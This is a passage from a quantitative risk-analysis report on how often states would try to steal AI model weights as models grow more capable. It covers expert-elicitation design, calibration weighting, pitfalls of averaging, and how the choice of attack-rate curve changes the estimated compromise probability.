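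The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas a number of attackers has no such limit. This is a problem for estimating state attacks, because λ is a quantity and the capability levels of most interest are the ones no model has reached.

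The experts' stated confidence was an inconsistent guide to who was right. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should arguably give a wider range. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance from the group average averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value only a third of the no-AI baseline and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels, which looks like a lapse in a study of AI-assisted crime, but in a study of state attacks it could be a considered view that no model on the list would reach the threshold.

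SaferAI also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. A constant percentage shortfall would lower a curve without changing its shape. However, the gap in total risk widened with task difficulty, and a growing shortfall could bend the curve. If human experts estimated 2, 8 and 18 attempts a year and the simulated experts' estimates were 0, 35 and 70 per cent lower, the simulated figures would be 2, 5.2 and 5.4, and a convex curve would appear to level off. Simulated experts might be useful for testing the wording of questions, but using them to supply the attack rate would be risky.

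None of SaferAI's numbers can be used for model theft, because AI is the attacker's tool in this study, not the target. The number of ransomware attacks rises with AI capability because AI makes attacks easier and may attract less skilled criminals, while the value of the small company they attack stays the same. A state trying to steal a model has more to gain when the model is more capable. One of the nine scenarios does concern OC5 espionage, but AI is the spies' tool there too, and the human experts didn't estimate it.

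Both effects operate at once, since a state with a good hacking model can attack more cheaply while it tries to steal a better one. Experts therefore need to be told which effect to include. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although more would probably try if success were more likely. This link is central to Ebel and Mitra's formula for states, so a question about attempts has to specify how good the developer's defences are.

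### Questions for a study of model theft

The organisers of an adapted study would need to define an attempt, and decide how to count borderline cases, before the first round. For example, an intelligence agency might bribe an employee, break into a supplier that serves three developers, or tell hackers who are already inside a network to start looking for weights. If experts count these cases differently, their estimates will differ even if they expect the same behaviour.

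Each of the five levels would describe the hardest job that the developer's best internal model could do reliably. The lowest would match today's best model, and the highest could be Anthropic's threshold of a model able to replace all its research staff. Hacking puzzles alone would be a poor basis for the levels, because a state may care more about military planning or AI research.

The question must also state how far behind the attacker is, since a state that has nearly caught up has less to gain. With five levels and two gaps, say three months and a year, there are ten cases. Separate estimates for OC4 and OC5 operations make twenty, well below the 50 in SaferAI's full design. One of the twenty questions might be:

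*The developer's best model can run a month-long research project without help. The attacking state's own best model is a year behind. The developer can stop almost all OC3 operations but not most OC4 ones. How many OC4 operations a year would all states together start against this developer?*

OC5 operations are probably much rarer than one a year, so it may be easier to ask experts how many years would pass between operations. An answer of twenty years converts to a rate of 0.05 per year.

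A second group of experts could estimate strategic value by judging how many times more a state would give up for the model at each capability level than for today's model. Their answers would supply the missing scale for v. If the same experts estimated both strategic value and attack rates, they might choose values that made their attack rates look reasonable.

Experts should also be asked directly whether they expect attempts to more than double between two models of almost equal capability and, if so, at what level and why. One expert might expect national leaders to order attacks, and another might expect states to start once a model is worth the cost of assembling a specialist team. Both would draw a step, but an order could come at almost any level of capability, while the second expert's step depends on the model's value. Experts should also say whether the rate would fall again if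 the developer lost its lead.

### Weighting the experts

IDEA does not ensure that the most careful expert has the most influence. Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the expert thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values would replace the ranges that experts choose for themselves in IDEA.

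The three values create four intervals, into which the true answers should fall 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. If sᵢ is the share that actually falls into interval i, pᵢ the share that should, and N the number of questions, the mismatch is

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

For a well-calibrated expert, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen minimum get no weight.

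Suppose there are ten questions. For one expert, the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals, which gives a mismatch of 0.9 and a calibration score of 0.83. Another expert is overconfident and gives ranges so narrow that the true answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, for a mismatch of 15 and a calibration score of 0.002. The second expert gets a better information score for the narrow ranges, but not nearly enough to offset the lower calibration score.

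Good calibration questions would be close to the real subject. A security company might provide unpublished figures, such as how many of its customers in the chip industry found a state intruder last year. Skill at estimating past intrusions may not carry over to predicting what leaders in Beijing or Moscow will do, but the score mainly penalises overconfidence, and people who are overconfident about intrusion counts are probably overconfident about foreign leaders too.

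Another test, suggested by SaferAI's work, would check whether experts know the current rate of state attacks. Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning. The reviewer objected to all three. Organisers could similarly tell some experts that the current rate is 2 attempts a year and others that it is 20, then reveal the deception before collecting the real estimates. If both groups found their figure equally believable, the experts would know little about the current rate, though they might still have useful views about how it would change.

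### How averaging hides a jump

Combining several experts' curves by averaging their answers at each capability level can produce a shape that no expert believes in.

Suppose five experts agree that states make 2 attempts a year now and that the rate will jump to 30, but disagree about when. They place the jump at v = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. (The first thinks it is happening already.)

| Attempts a year expected by | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 | v = 5 |
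|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expert 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expert 3 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expert 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Expert 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Mean | 7.6 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 30 |
| Geometric mean | 3.4 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The means lie exactly on the straight line 2 + 5.6v, although all five experts believe in a step. The geometric mean, which analysts often use for estimates that differ by large factors, grows exponentially, by 72 per cent with each unit of value. The median is a step at v = 3. The same answers therefore support the linear, convex or step-change model, depending on which average the analyst uses.

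If the five experts are equally credible, 18.8 is still the right forecast for the average number of attempts at v = 3, although the chance of compromise depends on the whole spread of answers. The straight line misleads analysts when new evidence arrives. If v reaches 3 and the developer, which detects every attempt, counts only 2 that year, an analyst using the line would conclude that states barely respond to value and expect about 2 attempts at v = 5. An analyst who had kept the five curves separate would drop Experts 1, 2 and 3 and expect 30 attempts at v = 5, as both remaining experts do.

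If experts disagree more at higher capability levels, as they did in SaferAI's study, averaging their answers can also create a false curve. Suppose the typical expert expects a linear rise of 2, 4 and 6 attempts at v = 1, 2 and 3, and about two-thirds of experts are within a factor of 1.35, 2.7 and 4.5 of those figures, respectively. If the answers follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, their means are 2.1, 6.6 and 18.5. These are close to the convex model's 2, 8 and 18, but the convexity comes entirely from a few very high answers at the upper levels.

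The remedy is to fit a separate curve to each expert's answers and then compare the curves. The comparison might show that four experts expect a step, and where they would put it, while three expect a convex rise and two expect no change. In SaferAI's pilot, Murray and colleagues averaged the experts' estimates for each task before fitting their curve. Several experts had commented that the two hardest tasks were at a different level of complexity, a view that could produce a jump in their individual estimates. SaferAI later drew all factors from one expert at a time, which suits this problem better, provided that the draw keeps the same expert across all capability levels.

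### Interpolation, shared sources and secrets

Fitting each expert separately still leaves the values between the levels undetermined. If an expert gives 2 attempts at v = 2 and 30 at v = 3, a straight line between them gives 24.4 at v = 2.8, but an expert who has a jump at v = 2.9 in mind would say 2. The threshold model could also fit both of the expert's original answers.

The second round could ask about a point halfway between the two levels where the expert's answers differ most. Each question halves the interval that contains the jump, so two would narrow it to a quarter of a unit. Experts may reasonably object that they can't tell a model at v = 2.5 from one at 2.75. In that case the organisers should record a range for the jump, since forcing the expert to pick a point would add precision that the expert doesn't have.

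The way questions are presented can also shape the curve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that human experts may have given steadily rising estimates partly because they saw all the tasks at once. For state attacks, this effect could hide a real fall in the attack rate, for example if a better model was so well protected that states switched to a competitor's. Presenting the capability levels in random order would help, although experts would soon work out the ranking.

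Shared sources are harder to deal with. Most people who work on AI security have read RAND's report, and many have read AI 2027. If nine experts all start from RAND's estimate of how many OC4 operations a leading state can run, their agreement mostly reflects that one estimate. When every pair of experts' errors has a correlation of ρ, n experts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, nine experts are worth 1.8, and inviting a hundred more would raise that only to about 2.

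The discussion round could make this worse, because experts hear each other's arguments before giving their final answers, but it is also the best chance to discover that several of them are relying on the same report. Experts should give their first estimates, with their sources, before they receive any background papers. Recruiting people from different fields would probably help more than recruiting more people, because former intelligence officers, incident responders and specialists in Chinese politics are less likely to have got their ideas from the same few documents.

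The most serious objection to a public study is that the people who know how often states attack AI developers may be forbidden to say, so the study would collect the opinions of people who don't know. Developers may not know how often they are attacked either. The Federation of American Scientists reports that roundtable participants said AI companies are slow to detect breaches and have limited internal visibility.

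Secrecy affects estimates of the curve's shape less than estimates of its height. An official with a complete list of last year's attempts could correct today's rate, λ₀, but the list wouldn't show how a foreign government would respond to a model that doesn't exist yet. Intelligence about how that government sets priorities would be more useful for predicting this. If analysts knew, for example, that a small committee reviewed targets once a year, they would have good reason to expect the attack rate to rise in steps.

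A government could run the same protocol with staff who have security clearances and publish only the number of experts who favoured each shape. Outsiders couldn't check the reasoning, and officials might want to make the threat look large. A public panel answering the same questions would at least show whether access to secrets changed the answers. If the two panels chose similar shapes, there would be less reason to worry about what the public experts didn't know, unless both had relied on the same reports.

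## How much the choice of curve changes the compromise probability

Disagreement about the curve matters only if it changes the compromise probability, and for some developers it barely does. The table below uses the formula 1 − exp(−pλT) to convert the running example's attack rates at v = 3 into the chance of at least one successful attempt in a year. The three values of p, which are invented like the rates, represent a very well defended developer, a moderately defended one, and one that a state can break into on half its attempts.

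| Model | Attempts a year | p = 0.1% | p = 5% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 | 0.6% | 26% | 95% |
| Convex (square) | 18 | 1.8% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| Convex (exponential) | 14.8 | 1.5% | 52% | 99.9% |
| Threshold | 12 | 1.2% | 45% | 99.8% |
| Step change | 30 | 3.0% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| Today's rate, for comparison | 2 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 63% |

At p = 5 per cent, the compromise probability ranges from 26 to 78 per cent, depending on the curve. At p = 50 per cent, compromise is almost certain under every curve. At p = 0.1 per cent, the highest probability is five times the lowest, but they are only 2.4 percentage points apart.

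If capability doubles from today's level (v = 2) and each attack has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding (p = 0.05), the probability of compromise is 33 per cent under the square model, 24 per cent under the exponential model and 18 per cent under the linear model. Under the threshold and step-change models, it stays at today's 9.5 per cent.

### Why the curve matters most in the middle

Write x for pλT, the expected number of successful attempts. The compromise probability is 1 − e^(−x), so a small proportional rise in the attack rate adds x·e^(−x) times that rise to the probability. Dividing by the probability itself gives the proportional effect:

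**x / (eˣ − 1)**

This ratio is close to 1 when x is small and close to 0 when x is large. A 1 per cent rise in attempts raises the compromise probability by 0.95 per cent of its own value at x = 0.1, 0.58 per cent at x = 1 and 0.16 per cent at x = 3. The effect in percentage points, x·e^(−x), peaks at x = 1, where the compromise probability is 63 per cent. In the running example at v = 3, the curves reach x = 1 at values of p between 3 and 17 per cent.

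The choice of curve therefore changes the compromise probability by the most percentage points for a moderately defended developer, and by the largest ratio for a well-defended one. An insurer setting a premium would care about the ratio, because a fivefold error in even a small probability makes the premium wrong by the same factor, while a developer asking whether theft is likely would care about the percentage-point change.

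The curves differ by more than a small change, but the largest possible gap between two of them has a simple formula too. If one curve gives r times as many attempts as another, the probabilities are furthest apart when the lower curve has x = ln r/(r − 1). The gap is then

r^(−1/(r−1)) × (1 − 1/r)

The largest possible gap between two curves' compromise probabilities is 25 percentage points for r = 2, 53.5 for r = 5 and 70 for r = 10. If an analyst's plausible curves all lie within a factor of two of each other, the choice of curve can't cause an error of more than 25 points, whatever p is. In the running example r is 5, and the gap is largest at p = 6.7 per cent, where the linear model gives 33.1 per cent and the step-change model gives 86.6 per cent.

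A longer period has the same effect as a higher p. For the developer with p at 0.1 per cent, the compromise probability over five years at v = 3 is 3 per cent under the linear model and 14 per cent under the step-change model, so the gap grows from 2.4 percentage points over one year to 11 over five.

A forecast covering the whole rise from v = 1 to v = 3 is less sensitive to the choice of curve than a forecast for a single year at v = 3. If value rises steadily from 1 to 3 over two years, the expected number of attempts is 8 for the linear model, 17.3 for the square, 12.8 for the exponential, 9 for the threshold and 18 for the step change. With p at 5 per cent, the compromise probabilities range from 33 to 59 per cent. In the step-change model, the rate stays at two attempts a year for the first eighteen months, which offsets much of the higher rate after the jump.

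### When the position of the step is uncertain

An analyst who expects attack rates to jump at a step will rarely know where the step is. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between v = 2 and v = 3, and value has reached 2.5, there is a 50 per cent chance that value has already passed it. With p at 5 per cent, the compromise probability for the year is 9.5 per cent if value is still below the step and 78 per cent if it is above. The correct estimate is the average of the two, about 44 per cent.

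For a fixed p, averaging the rates before applying the formula always overestimates the probability of compromise. The average of 16 attempts a year is the right forecast for the number of attempts, but putting it into the formula gives 55 per cent, which is too high. The probability levels off as attempts increase, because most of the extra attempts in the bad case come after one has already succeeded. The error is negligible at p = 0.1 per cent, where both methods give 1.6 per cent, but at p = 50 per cent the correct figure is 82 per cent and the averaged rate gives nearly 100 per cent.

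If value stays at 2.5 for three years, states have passed the step in either all of those years or none of them. The probability of compromise over the three years is 99 per cent if they have passed it and 26 per cent if they have not, which averages to 62 per cent. Treating each year as an independent 44 per cent chance mistakenly gives 82 per cent.

A year in which the developer notices no theft should also lower the estimate. If the developer would certainly notice a theft, the probability that states have passed the step falls from 50 to 20 per cent, and the compromise probability for the following year falls to 23 per cent. If it would notice only half of all thefts, the probability that states have passed the step falls only to 39 per cent.

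### Attempts that come in clusters

The formula also assumes that one attempt does not make another more likely. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of internet services and data breaches in which attacks came in bursts.

One way to allow for this is to let the year's attack rate vary at random around its average, following a gamma distribution with shape k. This is the negative binomial model from the regressions on incident data, with k = 1/α. The compromise probability becomes

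1 − (1 + x/k)^(−k)

A low k means that attempts are rare in most years and very frequent in a few. In the square model at p = 5 per cent, x = 0.9, and setting k = 0.5 lowers the compromise probability from 59 to 40 per cent. The average number of attempts is the same, but more of the successes fall in the same years.

A k of 0.5 is extreme, though, because it implies a standard deviation of 26 around an average of 18 attempts a year. If the variance were three times the mean, roughly the ratio in Klovak's data, k would be 9 and the probability would be 58 per cent, hardly different from the Poisson answer.

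Callegaro and colleagues use a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. In their main example, the rate starts at 27 attacks a year, each attack adds 9 to it, and that addition halves about every 17 days. This gives about 61 attacks in a year. They chose these numbers because they knew of no reliable estimate for a single organisation. Each attack directly triggers 0.6 others on average, so a burst averages 2.5 attacks. Applying the same clustering to the square model's 18 attempts gives a compromise probability of about 55 per cent, so a plausible amount of clustering lowers the probability by a few percentage points.

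In the paper's own comparison with a Poisson model, however, clustering slightly raises the benefit of spending on security. This is because the paper adds up the losses from every breach, so a second breach counts as much as the first, and because the defender can treat an attack as a warning that more are coming. For a stolen model, most of the harm probably comes from the first theft.

The probability of compromise also depends on whether incidents on a developer's machines are independent of one another. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, predict the chance that each of a company's machines will be involved in a security incident in the following week, then combine these probabilities across machines. Their data cover 110,924 machines at 23 organisations, and incidents appear in 0.134 per cent of the weekly records. At that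 rate, the chance of at least one incident in a week among a thousand machines is 74 per cent if the machines are independent, and 0.134 per cent if incidents always affect all of them together. Peters and Eian consider independence unlikely but leave modelling dependence over time to later work. An analyst who builds p for an AI developer out of its separate systems would also need to model the dependence between them.

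### Better operations instead of more of them

In the linear model at v = 3, with six OC4 operations a year and p at 5 per cent, adding an average of one OC5 operation a year with a 50 per cent chance of success raises x from 0.3 to 0.8 and the compromise probability from 26 to 55 per cent. Sending this better team changes the probability slightly more than replacing the linear curve with the exponential one.

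One OC5 operation a year against a single developer is a high rate, given that RAND expects only a handful against all targets. At one operation every twenty years, the probability of compromise rises only from 26 to 28 per cent.

The effect is largest for a developer that stops almost all OC4 operations. If p is 0.1 per cent for OC4 and 50 per cent for OC5, and one OC5 operation is expected each year, the linear model gives a compromise probability of 40 per cent and the step-change model gives 41 per cent. The shape of the OC4 curve therefore makes almost no difference. The analyst needs a curve for OC5 operations, for which there is even less evidence.

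*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separates the same two effects for attackers who use AI, calling a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift" and a larger number of attacks "volume uplift". Because the model multiplies its factors, each factor's share of the total increase is proportional to the logarithm of its own growth. If rising value triples the attack rate λ and doubles p, λ accounts for ln 3/(ln 3 + ln 2), or 61 per cent, of the growth in x.

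Across the study's nine scenarios, no factor consistently had the largest effect, and the number of attempts per attacker never did. λ may still be a major input, because it also includes the number of attackers, which the study counts separately. Language models supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios.

### Defences that respond

So far, p has stayed fixed while the prize tripled in value. If the developer improves its security in proportion, so that p falls from 5 to 1.7 per cent as v goes from 1 to 3, the linear model gives 9.5 per cent, the same as today's risk. The threshold model gives 18 per cent, the exponential 22, the square 26 and the step change 39.

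The calculation can also run backwards, from an acceptable risk to the defence it requires. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, do this for an American rule on travel documents at land borders. They had no good way to estimate how much terrorism the rule would prevent, so they worked out how much it would have to prevent to cover its cost. For an AI developer that wants to keep its compromise probability at 9.5 per cent when v reaches 3, the equivalent figures are:

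| Model | Highest acceptable p | Improvement from p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.7% | 3 times |
| Threshold | 0.83% | 6 times |
| Convex (exponential) | 0.68% | 7.4 times |
| Convex (square) | 0.56% | 9 times |
| Step change | 0.33% | 15 times |

Developers may find it easier to say whether they can make break-ins six times harder than to say which curve states will follow.

Whether defenders can afford to deter an attacker depends on how quickly spending lowers the probability of compromise. Ebel and Mitra define the "Price of Deterrence" as the spending at which a rational attacker stops trying. They use two standard formulas for the breach probability after spending z, which in their simplest versions are s₀/(z + 1) and s₀^(z+1), where s₀ is the probability before any spending. If s₀ is 75 per cent, the prize is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, and a unit of defence costs the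 same as an attempt, deterrence requires 6.9 units under the first formula and 7.2 under the second. If the prize doubles in value, the first formula requires 14.4 units and the second only 9.5. Deterrence costs about 70 per cent of the prize in both cases under the first formula, but the share falls from 72 to 48 per cent under the second. Under the second formula, defence therefore gets cheaper relative to the prize as models become more valuable.

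Well before that point, better security may provoke more attempts, as the rational-attacker models showed. In Ebel and Mitra's model, attempts peak when the breach probability is 63 per cent, which is also where the compromise probability is most sensitive, in percentage points, to the attack rate. A developer whose security improves from poor to moderate could therefore face more attempts just as the number of attempts begins to have its largest effect on the compromise probability.

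The speed of the rise also matters, because defences take time to improve. If the attack rate jumps to 30 and the developer needs six months to cut p from 5 to 0.33 per cent, its compromise probability for that year is 55 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if p stays at 5 per cent and 9.5 per cent if the new defences are in place all year. A gradual curve would give the developer more time. Security also decays without new investment, and Callegaro and colleagues assume that it loses about 18 per cent of its level in a year. In their simulations, a defender who adjusts spending after each attack does up to 15 per cent better than one who spends at the best constant rate, but only 2.6 per cent better if security was already high.

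Attackers also respond to defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists research their options before acting. A state may well likewise time its attacks for when a developer is weakest. For example, a developer's p might be 20 per cent for three months of the year, perhaps while it moves to a new data centre, and zero for the other nine. Its average p is then 5 per cent, and six attempts spread evenly over the year give the familiar 26 per cent chance of compromise. If spies learn about the move and make all six attempts in those three months, the chance is 70 per cent. Neither λ nor the average p has changed, so an analyst who estimated each separately would miss the difference.

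The next table applies three of these changes to every curve, starting from p = 5 per cent at v = 3.

| Model | Original | Clustered attempts (k = 0.5) | One OC5 operation a year added | p cut to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26% | 21% | 55% | 9.5% |
| Convex (square) | 59% | 40% | 75% | 26% |
| Convex (exponential) | 52% | 37% | 71% | 22% |
| Threshold | 45% | 33% | 67% | 18% |
| Step change | 78% | 50% | 86% | 39% |

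In each case the gap between the lowest and highest curves shrinks from 52 points to about 30. The original example exaggerates how much the choice of curve matters, partly because p = 5 per cent is close to the value where the gap is widest.

### Treating the curve as one more uncertain input

A full analysis would give each curve a weight, possibly from an expert panel, and run a simulation instead of relying on one curve. Each run draws one curve according to the weights, then draws that curve's parameters, such as today's rate, the exponent, or the position and size of the step. It also draws p and any change in p that the attack rate would cause, then calculates a compromise probability. The main estimate is the average over many thousands of runs. A run that covers several years has to keep the same curve throughout, for the same reason that the 44 per cent chance wasn't a new chance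 each year.

The estimated compromise probability is less sensitive to the weights on the five curves than to the choice of a single curve. With equal weights, p at 5 per cent and v at 3, the estimate is 52 per cent. Doubling the weight on the step change raises it to 56 per cent, and doubling the weight on the linear model lowers it to 48 per cent.

The simulation can also show whether uncertainty about p or about the curve matters more. Suppose p is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 12.5 per cent, and all the curves are equally likely. Then p accounts for 69 per cent of the variance in the 15 resulting probabilities, the curve for 29 per cent, and the interaction between them for the rest. If p could instead be 0.1, 5 or 50 per cent, it would account for 94 per cent of the variance and the curve for less than 3 per cent. The two would matter equally if the analyst knew p to within a factor of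 about 1.9 either way. On these invented figures, a developer would learn more from testing its own defences than from studying its attackers until it knew p to within a factor of about two.

Such rankings depend on how wide a range the analyst gives each input, as the published terrorism model shows. LaTourrette and Willis used a model from the catastrophe-modelling company RMS and set terrorism risk at half, equal to and twice the standard estimate. Annual losses varied by a factor of four, and the reduction in risk that the border rule had to achieve ranged from 6.6 to 26 per cent. Using different prices for deaths and injuries changed losses by a factor of about 2.5, and varying both inputs gave losses from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Their conclusion that losses depend mainly on the risk level reflects the range they chose for it. Losses in their calculation are proportional to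 the risk level, so halving and doubling it always gives a factor of four. If they had varied it by a quarter either way, the price put on casualties would have mattered more.

After a later change to the same model, its output fell less than proportionally to the number of attempts. According to Guy Carpenter's *RMS Global Probabilistic Terrorism Model* (2014), a note from a reinsurance broker, RMS cut its estimate of planned large attacks in the United States by 25 per cent, from four a year to three, but the expected frequency of attacks, and with it the average annual loss, fell by only 19 per cent. The compromise formula gives similar results. With x set to 0.224 per plot, it gives 0.59, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.36 for 4, 3.5, 3 and 2 plots, while the RMS frequencies are 0.61, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.36. Guy Carpenter doesn't explain how RMS gets from plots to frequencies, and a straight line with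 a suitable intercept fits the four numbers just as well.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the closest comparison in cybersecurity, measures how far the whole distribution of risk shifts once one factor is known. It found that the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage contribute about equally to the uncertainty. This kind of measure suits the step-change model better than variance does, because an uncertain step produces two separate clusters of outcomes. The analysis should report both outcomes, 9.5 per cent and 78 per cent, because their average of 44 per cent is close to neither.

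In the same study's OC5 espionage scenario, the estimated risk fell when the spies gained access to current AI. This was partly because the simulated experts had replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrower, more symmetrical one, which lowered the average. An analyst who used a long-tailed distribution for today's attack rate and a symmetrical one for the rate at v = 3 could get a false fall in estimated risk for the same reason.

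None of these analyses compares different curves for how the number of attacks depends on a target's value, so they can't be used to check the figures here directly. However, *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) advised the US Department of Homeland Security to look for risk estimates that are robust to uncertainty about the threat. An AI developer could similarly choose a level of security that is good enough under every plausible curve. The compromise probability at v = 3 stays at or below 10 per cent under all five curves only if p is no higher than 0.35 per cent. The step-change model sets that limit. With the same defences, the probability under the linear model would be about 2 per cent.
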